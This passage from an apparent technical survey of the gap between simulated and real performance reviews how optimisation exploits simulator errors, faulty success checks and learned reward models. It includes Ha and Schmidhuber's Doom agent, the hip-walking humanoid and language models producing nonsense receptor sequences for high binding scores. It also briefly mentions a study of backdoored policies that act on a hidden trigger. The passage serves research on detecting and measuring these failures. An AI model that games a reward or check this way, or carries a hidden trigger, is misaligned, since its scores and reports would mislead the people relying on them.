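Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael note that researchers usually randomize over a simulator's errors instead of locating them. The roboticist Nick Jakobi developed a deliberate version of this in the 1990s. His method was to model reasonably well the features of the world that a behaviour needs, and to vary all the other features at random from trial to trial so that evolution could not produce a controller that relied on them. With a small wheeled robot, Jakobi and his colleagues found that behaviour in simulation and reality matched best when the simulated noise was realistic.

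Noise lowers an exploit's average reward, but training will still favour the exploit unless the noise makes it fail often enough. If an exploit earns 100 when it works and nothing when it fails, while a legitimate gait always earns 60, training favours the legitimate gait only if the exploit fails in more than 40% of rollouts.

Memory can weaken this defence. When the noise stays the same throughout a rollout, a policy with memory can briefly try the exploit and walk normally if it fails. With a 50% failure rate, this policy earns almost 80, so training keeps the exploit. On a real robot, the attempt might be harmless or might break something.

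The engineer also has to know what the simulator models badly. Baker and colleagues randomized the team sizes, boxes and walls, but box surfing still appeared because the force behind it worked the same way in every game.

### Reproducing the behaviour

An engineer can investigate a suspicious behaviour by trying to reproduce it without the trained policy. The benchmark in the can experiment includes a scripted controller that knows every object's exact position. This controller failed the can task in 22 scenes, and 16 of these failures included an ejection, so the problem was not specific to trained policies. Zhou and colleagues could then replay a rollout exactly and change one setting at a time to find the cause. They had to repeat every command from the start, because restoring a saved state in PhysX after objects have touched shifts their later paths by millimetres or centimetres.

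Writing a script is easy for a can in a basket, but much harder for an exploit that depends on a long series of precisely timed movements. Somebody also has to notice the behaviour first. Zhou and colleagues' program flags objects that start moving too fast after a contact, so it would miss an exploit that involves only slow movement. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of its alarms that people checked were real.

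Tests on real hardware show whether a behaviour works there, but only under the conditions tested. Researchers can also use them to check repairs to the simulator. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the faulty threshold in PhysX, the simulated ranking of five robot policies matched their ranking on a real robot.

Optimization can also exploit a loose success condition on real hardware. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical electronic circuits to oscillate 25,000 times per second. One circuit with a near-perfect score turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring covered only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles, and the radio signal was stable enough over that time to pass.

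Ordinary tests may not reveal deliberate sabotage. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that tampering with a simulator can produce a policy, even one for a real robot, that behaves normally until a chosen trigger sets off a hidden action.

### Useful designs from the same search

Blocking every strange behaviour would also block good solutions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. The textbook design steers gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun in loops that drifted toward the light. Although spinning looked inefficient, it still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not correct its course quickly enough. It also tolerated differences between robots better, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often. The controllers evolved on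 physical robots, so no simulator error can explain the result.

Discoveries made in simulation need more caution. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways in which a damaged six-legged robot could walk, sorting the gaits by how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that walking with no feet on the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait might be useful to a robot with broken feet. However, an evolved lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The design met every written requirement because none of them limited the thickness.

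A high score doesn't show whether an agent has found a useful new behavior or exploited an error in the simulator, and a rule that prevents the exploits may also prevent useful behaviors. Simulated walking tasks usually end a rollout when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. In 2024, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a simulated humanoid while searching for varied gaits. Dharna and colleagues report that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Whether a real humanoid could move this way would depend on the friction between its hips and the floor, which the simulator may model incorrectly.

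## How well simulated scores predict real performance

A policy can score well in simulation because it has real skill, because it exploits a flaw in the simulator, or by luck. To find out how far to trust simulated scores, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, and check whether the policies that do better in simulation also do better on the robot.

### A navigation robot in a scanned room

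In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared simulated scores with real performance for Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that had just been used for a public navigation contest. The robot receives camera images and the distance and direction to a goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

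The researchers trained nine policies in Habitat, with different sensors and simulator settings. They arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts in a laboratory room, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran each policy three times on each of five routes per layout, both in the room and in its digital copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

With settings close to the contest's, almost every policy reached nearly 100% success in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A second score, which gives less credit to routes with detours, had a correlation of 0.60. On that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in reality than in simulation.

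The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. The second score also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so sliding around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues then kept the policies and real results the same and tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the second score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. These figures probably overstate the simulator's accuracy a little, because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted the same nine policies.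 But turning off sliding also makes the simulator more realistic, since real robots can't slide this way.

*Rethinking Sim2Real*, a later study of navigation with two simulators and three four-legged robots, found that making the simulation more realistic did not improve transfer to reality.

### Correlation and rank violation

Most studies now report two measures. Let $x_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy *i* and $y_i$ its real one, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie to a straight line:

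$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulator can mislead someone who is choosing between policies. If simulation and reality put two policies in opposite orders, their violation is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. Each policy's largest violation goes into the average:

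$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

Here is an example with four policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 75% | 20 points |
| C | 40% | 35% | 0 |
| D | 20% | 30% | 0 |

The correlation is high, at 0.89, but an engineer who chose by simulated score would pick B and lose 20 points of real success. The mean maximum rank violation is (20 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 10 points.

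Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), who proposed the second measure in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that correlation depends heavily on the range of policies tested. Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 55% and 60% of the time in reality, and 60%, 55% and 50% in simulation. The order is reversed and the correlation is −1. Adding a fourth policy that always fails in both raises the correlation to 0.96, although the simulator is no better at ranking the three useful policies.

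Correlation and rank violations don't show how close simulated success rates are to real ones. If every simulated rate were half the real one, the correlation would be 1 and there would be no rank violations, but a policy that succeeds 80% of the time in reality would succeed 40% of the time in simulation, a performance gap of 40 percentage points.

### Testing robot policies in simulation

Many policies for handling objects learn from real demonstrations, and their developers use simulation only to test them. To test such policies, Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests that copies two real robot setups. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one. They also put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects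 and the arm.

For six policies on three kinds of task, SIMPLER's scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with real performance and a mean maximum rank violation of 5.6 points. The usual low-effort alternative, measuring how closely a policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.31. One of the six policies came from the very beginning of training, which probably raised SIMPLER's correlation in the same way as the always-failing policy above.

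SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before anyone had tested for it on a real robot. In simulation, the success rate of the policy Octo-Base depended strongly on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X, another policy, was less sensitive to it. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

SIMPLER looks less accurate when tested with newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The tests varied the camera image, layout, instruction wording and objects, except that SIMPLER had no test with new objects. The last column below shows how many of these kinds of change had the same best policy in simulation and in reality.

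| Simulator | Average correlation | Average rank violation | Best policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 12.8 points | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 6.0 points | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 3.0 points | 3 of 4 |

The differences in the last column are small because one policy, π0.5, was the best in most of the real tests. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked it first every time, so an engineer who always chose π0.5 without running a simulation would have done as well as one who relied on either of them.

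Five policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.79 from five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.98. *H2RBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, gets 16 points by pooling results from four methods on four tasks. But pooling can inflate the correlation if some tasks are easier in both simulation and reality.

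*A Practical Recipe* found that simulated scores agreed better with real performance when each policy first trained briefly on data from the simulator. In REALM, the average correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and the rank violation halved. A policy that has never seen simulated images may fail because of how they look, and brief training on them removes this problem. Too much training reduces agreement, because the policy learns fixed movements for the simulated scenes and its score no longer shows how well it generalises.

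### Scenes rebuilt from reality

SIMPLER uses scenes built largely by hand. *SimFoundry* (2026) automates scene creation for training and testing policies. *Real2SimLab* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for scoring coding agents that turn a video of a real event into a simulation program.

Automation may reduce accuracy somewhat. A study of a two-armed robot, reported by Li, Luo and colleagues, compared a careful reconstruction of the robot's workplace with one made using a standard open-source recipe. The average error in the simulated scores was 7.0 points with the careful reconstruction and 17.5 with the standard one. The careful reconstruction's scores also correlated more strongly with real performance (0.90 versus 0.51), but ten combinations of task and policy were too few to establish that difference.

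RobotArena ∞, described in the same survey, turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes. Its automatic ranking of six policies exactly matched a ranking from 8,749 human comparisons. However, the developers compared RobotArena ∞ with real trials for only one task and three policies, so the result mainly shows that the automatic rankings match human judgment. Some researchers now use a video model instead of a physics engine.

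### Faulty success conditions

A simulator can model the physics well and still give a wrong score if the program that checks for success is faulty. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested a general coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, on three benchmarks of simulated robot tasks and analysed 413 failures. In 98 of them, about a quarter, the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. In 14 attempts, for example, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 millimetres, but the check required more than 140.

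Faulty conditions were much more common in LIBERO-PRO, where 59 of 104 failures had one, than in RoboCasa365 (38 of 302) or CaP-Bench (1 of 7). The agent's success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 87%, and it would be 94% if all 59 attempts had counted as successes. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different agent, which caused only 61 of 142 failures. Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement of what an instruction means.

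A check can also be too lenient. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for mismatches between instructions and checking programs in three benchmarks with 142 tasks. Their system then staged each suspected error in the simulator, and a second model examined pictures of the result and confirmed 61 defects. In 40 of them the program passed incorrect work, and in the other 21 it rejected correct work.

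In one task, the robot has to shake a bottle, but the success check passes as soon as the robot lifts the bottle three centimetres. In another, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check tests only whether the mouse is above the stand and the gripper has received the command to open, so it passed while the gripper still held the mouse 21 centimetres up. Developers usually test such checks on scripted demonstrations, which don't reveal these errors because they complete the task properly.

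Song and colleagues repaired the checks by measuring the force between the fingers and the object instead of the command, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second. When they rescored existing rollouts, up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts changed between success and failure. The effect could be much larger if the faulty check were used as a training reward.

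### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real trials are unbiased but few. SureSim, a method by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combines the two to estimate one policy's real success rate. The researchers run a small number *n* of trials both on the robot and in a matching simulated scene, and a large number *N* in simulation only. If $y_i$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

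$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average of the simulation-only trials, and the second corrects its bias. For example, say the simulation-only average is 70%, and the policy scores 65% in simulation and 55% in reality in the paired trials. The simulation score is 10 points too high in the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

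This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it imprecise. With unlimited simulated trials, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $y_i - f_i$ between real and simulated scores. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than the variance of the real scores alone only if ρ is above 0.5.

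The correlation here is across scenes for one policy, whereas studies like SIMPLER measure correlation across policies. A simulator may rank policies correctly but still not predict which objects a given policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The results fit the calculation:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
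|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 60 paired scores and 700 simulated ones narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points. The formal guarantee requires all scenes to come from the same distribution. Most objects in the simulation-only trials came from a separate online library, so the guarantee holds only approximately in this experiment.

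If trials on real robots took less human labor, there would be less need to rely on simulated scores. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real robots with little human help. Li, Luo and colleagues report that it ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions.

### Why training can break a correlation

A correlation between simulated and real scores describes only the policies used to compute it. Suppose an engineer trusts the correlation of 0.89 in the four-policy example and trains a fifth policy in that simulator. If the new policy finds an exploit and scores 95% in simulation but 10% in reality, the correlation across the five policies falls to 0.08 and the mean maximum rank violation rises from 10 to 46 points, even though the simulator is the same.

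The first four policies failed for ordinary reasons, such as a clumsy grasp, that lower the score in both simulation and reality. Training can find behaviour that none of the four tried, so the original comparison does not cover it.

Habitat's results show this effect on a small scale. Three of the nine policies were trained with sliding on. In the simulated room with sliding, the score that penalises detours was on average 0.16 too high for these three and 0.08 too high for the other six. The two groups were also trained with different amounts of random error in their movements, so sliding may not explain the whole difference. Kadian and colleagues kept the policies fixed while they adjusted the simulator, so their final correlation of 0.84 does not guarantee that a policy trained with the new settings would transfer equally well.

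Repeated testing can also inflate simulated scores, even when no policy exploits the simulator. In a study that Li, Luo and colleagues review, researchers ran 27 simulated evaluations of 100 episodes each and picked the best result, which overstated the winner's success rate by 9.8 percentage points. If every policy succeeded half the time, chance alone would produce an overstatement of about 10 points.

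In RLE-Bench, another benchmark in the survey, coding agents design the training of robot policies, guided by a development score. When the agents could practice on the final tasks, this score was within 5 points of the official score. When the final test included disturbances the agents had never seen, the official score was lower than the development score by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 points on another, even though everything took place in simulation.

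The obvious safeguard is to repeat the comparison after training, with the new policy included, as FetchMan's developers did with their humanoid robot.

### Agents in simulated software and workplaces

Language-model agents that book flights or update databases also learn and take tests in simplified environments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that the problems these agents meet in real use are the familiar ones from robotics. They divide them into four gaps:

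| Gap | Example for a robot | Example for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or blocked camera | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
| Action | Motors that lag or miss their target | Several tools with similar names or functions |
| Transition | Wrong friction or mass | Tools that time out or return incomplete data |
| Reward | A score that omits part of the goal | A score that ignores cost and delay |

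Their main evidence concerns the observation gap and comes from an earlier study in which researchers gave agents the same requests in several languages. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

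Changing the language also reversed rankings. Of the five models tested, GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English but the lowest in Chinese, so an English-only test would have been a poor way for a company with Chinese customers to compare them. All five models are now old, and newer ones may handle the change of language better.

Liu and colleagues recommend remedies from robotics, such as randomizing during training how requests are worded, which tools are available and which failures occur. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test whether this training helps.

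The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (November 2026) that AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales because programming and mathematics are easier to simulate. In his view, Go, programming and formal mathematics have precise rules that a training environment can reproduce almost perfectly, while most office work involves other people and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts the common prediction that AI will begin to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

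He compares this with robotics, where walking is much easier to simulate than using a hammer. The hammer example supports his point less than it seems to, because it comes from a 2017 project in which a policy trained by trial and error held the hammer awkwardly even in simulation. That shows how hard it was to learn a good grip from rewards alone, not that a good simulated grip fails in reality.

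The most serious objection to Lee's argument is that a model may be able to become good at a job without an accurate simulation of it. ANYmal walked through mud and snow that its simulators did not contain. Skills can also carry over from a field that is easy to simulate to one that isn't. The coding agent in *OpenRUA* was not trained as a robot policy, yet it completed 99% of the tasks in CaP-Bench and 87% of those in LIBERO-PRO by writing its own programs to interpret camera images and move the robot's arm. If programming skill transfers this well to robots, it might also transfer to parts of law or architecture that nobody has simulated.

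So far, the evidence for such transfer is incomplete. The same agent completed only 39% of the household tasks in RoboCasa365, and all three benchmarks are simulations in which a program checks the result. A lawyer's or salesperson's success depends on how other people respond, and these results don't refute Lee's claim that this is hard to reproduce in training. But companies can also train agents on the results of their real work, which is slower and more expensive than simulation but avoids errors caused by an inaccurate simulator.

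## Learned models used as simulators

A physics engine can simulate only what somebody has described with equations and 3D models. A neural network can learn from recordings to predict what follows each action, and a policy can train on those predictions. ANYmal's simulator already used such a network to model the robot's motors. A world model uses a network in place of the whole simulator, so a policy can learn to handle things that are hard to describe with equations, such as crumpled towels and living cells. But the predictions are reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings, and training tends to lead the policy away from those situations.

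### Why a policy finds the bad predictions

In the simplest case, a network $f_\theta$ takes a state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state. Training adjusts its weights θ to minimise the average error over a collection *D* of recorded steps, where *s′* is the state that really followed:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\lVert f_\theta(s,a) - s'\rVert^2\big]$$

The average covers only situations in *D*, so nothing in training corrects the predictions anywhere else.

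Suppose a toy car needs 0.1*v*² metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second, and every recording shows it braking from 1 or 2 metres per second. A model that fits a straight line to these recordings predicts a stopping distance of 0.3*v* − 0.2 metres. Between the two speeds, it is wrong by at most 2.5 centimetres. At the car's top speed of 6 metres per second, it predicts 1.6 metres, but the car needs 3.6. A policy trained in this model and rewarded for reaching a wall quickly without hitting it will learn to drive at top speed and brake 1.6 metres from the wall. The real car then hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second.

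The policy ends up at 6 metres per second because the model underestimates the stopping distance at that speed, so driving fast gets a high reward in the model. A neural network can fit more complicated curves than a straight line, but it can be just as wrong outside its training data.

### An agent trained inside its own model of a game

The best-known early example comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. In a 2026 survey also titled *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with showing that an agent can train entirely in a simulation generated by its own model.

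One of Ha and Schmidhuber's tests used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. Another learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The agent then practised using only these predictions.

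It discovered ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. The model predicted a range of possible next frames and drew one at random, and a setting called the temperature controlled how much the draws varied. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
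|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the model hardly ever produced a fireball, and the agent trained in it did worse in the real game than random play, which survived 210 steps. More randomness made the exploits unreliable, much like the noise that Jakobi added to his robot simulations. However, an engineer who relied on scores in the model would have chosen 0.10, the worst temperature, so finding the best one required testing agents in the real game.

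### Training a robot inside generated video

For a robot, the recordings are videos together with the commands the robot was carrying out. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used a video world model to improve OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitation. Their method has four steps:

1. The world model starts from a single camera image, and the policy receives an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy responds to those frames, for up to 40 steps.
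2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, looks at the frames and returns 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise.
3. After eight rollouts of the same task, the group-relative update makes the actions in the successful rollouts more probable.
4. The finished policy runs on a real robot arm at the AutoEval test station, 50 times per task.

Sharma and colleagues compared this policy with its starting point and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, the physics-based copy of the same robot setup. The figures are real success rates:

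| Task | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The two eggplant results are far too large to be due to chance. They are also impressive because the world-model training did not include these four tasks, whereas the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of them. But the two runs differed in more than the simulator. In SIMPLER, the starting policy almost never finished any task except closing the drawer, so a pass/fail reward gave it nothing to learn from, and the researchers switched to partial credit. The results show that training in generated video can work on real hardware, but they do not show that a video model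 is generally a better simulator than a physics engine.

Imitating the generated successes worked much less well. Sharma and colleagues trained the starting policy to copy a mix of real demonstrations and generated rollouts that a vision-language model judged successful, but its real-world average rose only from 28.5% to about 29%. They suggest that this policy overfitted to the generated videos and was more vulnerable to errors by the world model and the judge.

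Some of their other results are less convincing because they were measured on rollouts generated by the same world model used in training. Adding distracting objects to the starting images raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 74% to 78%, and adding new instructions raised it to 81%. Part of these gains could come from exploiting the model's errors.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also measured the effect on hardware. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The resulting policy also finished its successful attempts faster on average, which the paper attributes to fewer corrective movements.

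### Does a generated rollout end as the real one would?

The reward in World-Gymnast is correct only if the generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have. Wan and colleagues call this property outcome preservation. If *y* is the real outcome of a sequence of actions and $\hat y$ the generated one, each either 0 or 1, the share of rollouts that preserve the outcome is

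$$P(\hat y = y)$$

This is a stricter requirement than matching a policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 real rollouts, and the world model predicts the wrong outcome for ten of the successes and ten of the failures, the simulated success rate is also 50%, but 20 of the 100 rewards are wrong.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which Wan and colleagues call VeoEval, tested a video model as a tool for evaluating finished policies. The researchers fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot data to predict the views of four cameras from the robot's planned movements. People judged whether each eight-second generated rollout succeeded, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot.

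The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on familiar tasks. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt the best policy most. New distracting objects did the least harm, a new background did more, and a new object to handle did the most. Across these conditions, success rates in generated and real trials had a correlation of 0.86.

However, the simulated success rates were too low. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and contact with small objects was especially hard to generate. If the underestimate is similar for every policy, the ranking is still correct. But even a model that underestimates success can occasionally simulate a success where the real robot would fail, and a policy trained in that model would learn to repeat the behavior that produced it.

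Other video models err in the opposite direction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied models that over 100 teams had submitted to a public competition. The teams' models generated 324,000 short segments, and 20 to 30 of these make up one complete attempt at a task, so the number of full rollouts was roughly 11,000 to 16,000. Three people scored each rollout on this scale:

| Score | Outcome | Video |
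|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as the real one | Accurate |
| 2 | Same as the real one | Flawed |
| 1 | Wrong | Stable |
| 0 | Wrong | Collapsed |

Models with the same average score on this scale can differ in how often they get the outcome right. A model that always scores 2 gets every outcome right, while one that scores 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise also averages 2 but gets a third of the outcomes wrong.

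Ma and colleagues found that the competition models often overestimated real success, because their videos looked plausible even when the robot's actions were poor. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates on tasks such as folding paper boxes, but it still underestimates failures that depend on contact, which they list as a problem for future work. Their headline improvement of 14.9% over an existing video model is in the average of six automatic measures of video quality and motion, not in how often the model predicted the right outcome.

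Some of those automatic measures predict outcomes poorly. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. General visual quality had a correlation of 0.78, but partly because the human scores also depend on how the video looks.

To replace the human judges, Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict their scores. Its score matched the human score exactly for 87.8% of videos and was within one level for 99.2%. An error of one level can still matter, because a score of 1 means a wrong outcome and a score of 2 means a right one. The model could therefore be wrong about the outcome in 1% to 12% of cases.

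Video models have particular difficulty with attempts that almost succeed, because a gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side looks nearly the same as one that closes correctly. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) addresses this by including near-successes in its training data. Its world model also predicts success or failure along with the frames, so it needs no separate judge.

### A language model rewarded by a model of cells

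Biologists also need simulated outcomes, because testing one prediction about a cell requires a laboratory experiment. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with rewards from a much smaller network that predicts how cells respond when one gene becomes less active.

Each question is whether reducing the activity of one gene, called a knockdown, would measurably change the activity of another gene in a particular cell line. For example, one question is whether knocking down AARS would change the activity of ATAD2B in a line of liver cells. The language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no.

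If an experiment has already answered the question, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Otherwise, the reward for answer *o* to question *q* comes from the cell model *M*:

$$r(q,o) = p(q,o \mid M), \qquad 0 \le p \le 1$$

If the cell model gives an 80% chance that the second gene changes, answering "yes" presumably earns 0.8 and answering "no" earns 0.2. The full reward is twice this score plus smaller rewards for using the right format and mentioning the genes.

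Training uses GRPO with four answers per question. As with the graded equation solvers, GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so it largely discards the cell model's confidence. If two answers are "yes", two are "no", and all four have the same format, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the cell model's probability is 80% or 51%. A prediction barely better than chance therefore changes the language model as much as a confident one.

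The benchmark, PerturbQA, contains results from real knockdown experiments in four cell lines. About 14% of its questions have the answer "yes", judging from the reported scores, so Istrate and colleagues report the average of the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions, called balanced accuracy:

| System | Real effects found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
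| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained on the task | 52.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| SUMMER, an earlier system | 62.6% | 2.8% | 79.9% |
| rbio1, rewards from the cell model | 80.7% | 9.8% | 85.5% |
| rbio1, rewards from experiments | 82.7% | 6.1% | 88.3% |

Training with the cell model's rewards achieved most of the improvement that training with experimental data did. The remaining difference matters to someone choosing experiments because most gene pairs have no effect, so a false-alarm rate even a few percentage points higher produces many wrong predictions. About 69% of the effects predicted by the model trained on experimental data were real, compared with 57% for the model trained with the cell model's rewards.

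With a fifth of the training data, rewards from the cell model worked nearly as well as rewards from experiments (balanced accuracies of 79.2% and 80.4%). Mixing the two at random gave 82.5%, so the cell model seems most useful as a supplement when experimental data are scarce.

The cell model was trained on experimental data, although Istrate and colleagues describe the approach as learning from simulations instead of such data. In their strictest test, they fitted the cell model to three of the cell lines and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards. The resulting language model performed about as well as one trained directly on experimental data from the same three. The approach is useful if nobody has yet studied the fourth cell line, but it still requires experiments. The benchmark table omits the cell model's score, so it is unclear whether the language model improved on the cell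 model or only learned to put the same predictions into words.

### Nonsense sequences with high binding scores

In rbio1, the language model can only answer yes or no, which leaves it little room to exploit the cell model. A model that designs molecules has far more room, and *Iterative attack-and-defend framework for improving TCR-epitope binding prediction models* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such exploitation.

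T-cell receptors are proteins on immune cells that recognise fragments of viruses, tumours and other targets. Researchers want to design receptors for a given fragment, and have trained networks to predict whether the two will bind. Zhang and colleagues used such a predictor to reward a language model that writes receptor sequences, with one letter for each amino acid. The language model began to produce sequences such as "AY", which is far too short to be a real receptor but received a high binding score.

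They then produced such failures deliberately, attacking five predictors with different designs. For a receptor *t* and a target fragment *e*, the reward was the predictor's output before its conversion to a probability *p*:

$$r(t) = \log\frac{p(t,e)}{1-p(t,e)}$$

This reward is 0 when the predictor assigns equal probability to binding and non-binding, and it has no upper limit. The language model can therefore always increase its reward by finding a sequence with a higher predicted probability of binding.

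To identify the false passes, Zhang and colleagues looked for sequences that scored well on binding but poorly on plausibility. One plausibility test measured similarity to known receptors. The other used a language model trained on about 2.6 million real receptors to calculate how probable each sequence was. They collected 9,694 implausible pairs of receptor and target across the five predictors. The table shows how many each predictor correctly rejected:

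| Predictor | Original | With simple filters | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATM-TCR | 23% | 79% | 80% |
| ERGO-LSTM | 31% | 82% | 92% |
| PiTE | 18% | 79% | 99% |
| catELMo MLP | 12% | 85% | 99% |
| netTCR-2.0 | 10% | 80% | 97% |

The filters reject sequences with fewer than 5 or more than 30 letters, or with too much repetition. They reject "AY", but about a fifth of the false passes resemble real receptors closely enough to get through.

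The likely cause is the training data. Databases contain many receptors that bind a target but few tested pairs that don't, so developers usually create negative examples by matching real receptors with the wrong targets. The predictors were therefore trained only on real receptors, with no examples of nonsense sequences. However, nobody tested the 9,694 pairs in a laboratory. The label "false" depends on the plausibility tests, so an unusual sequence that really binds would also count as an error.

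### Keeping rollouts short

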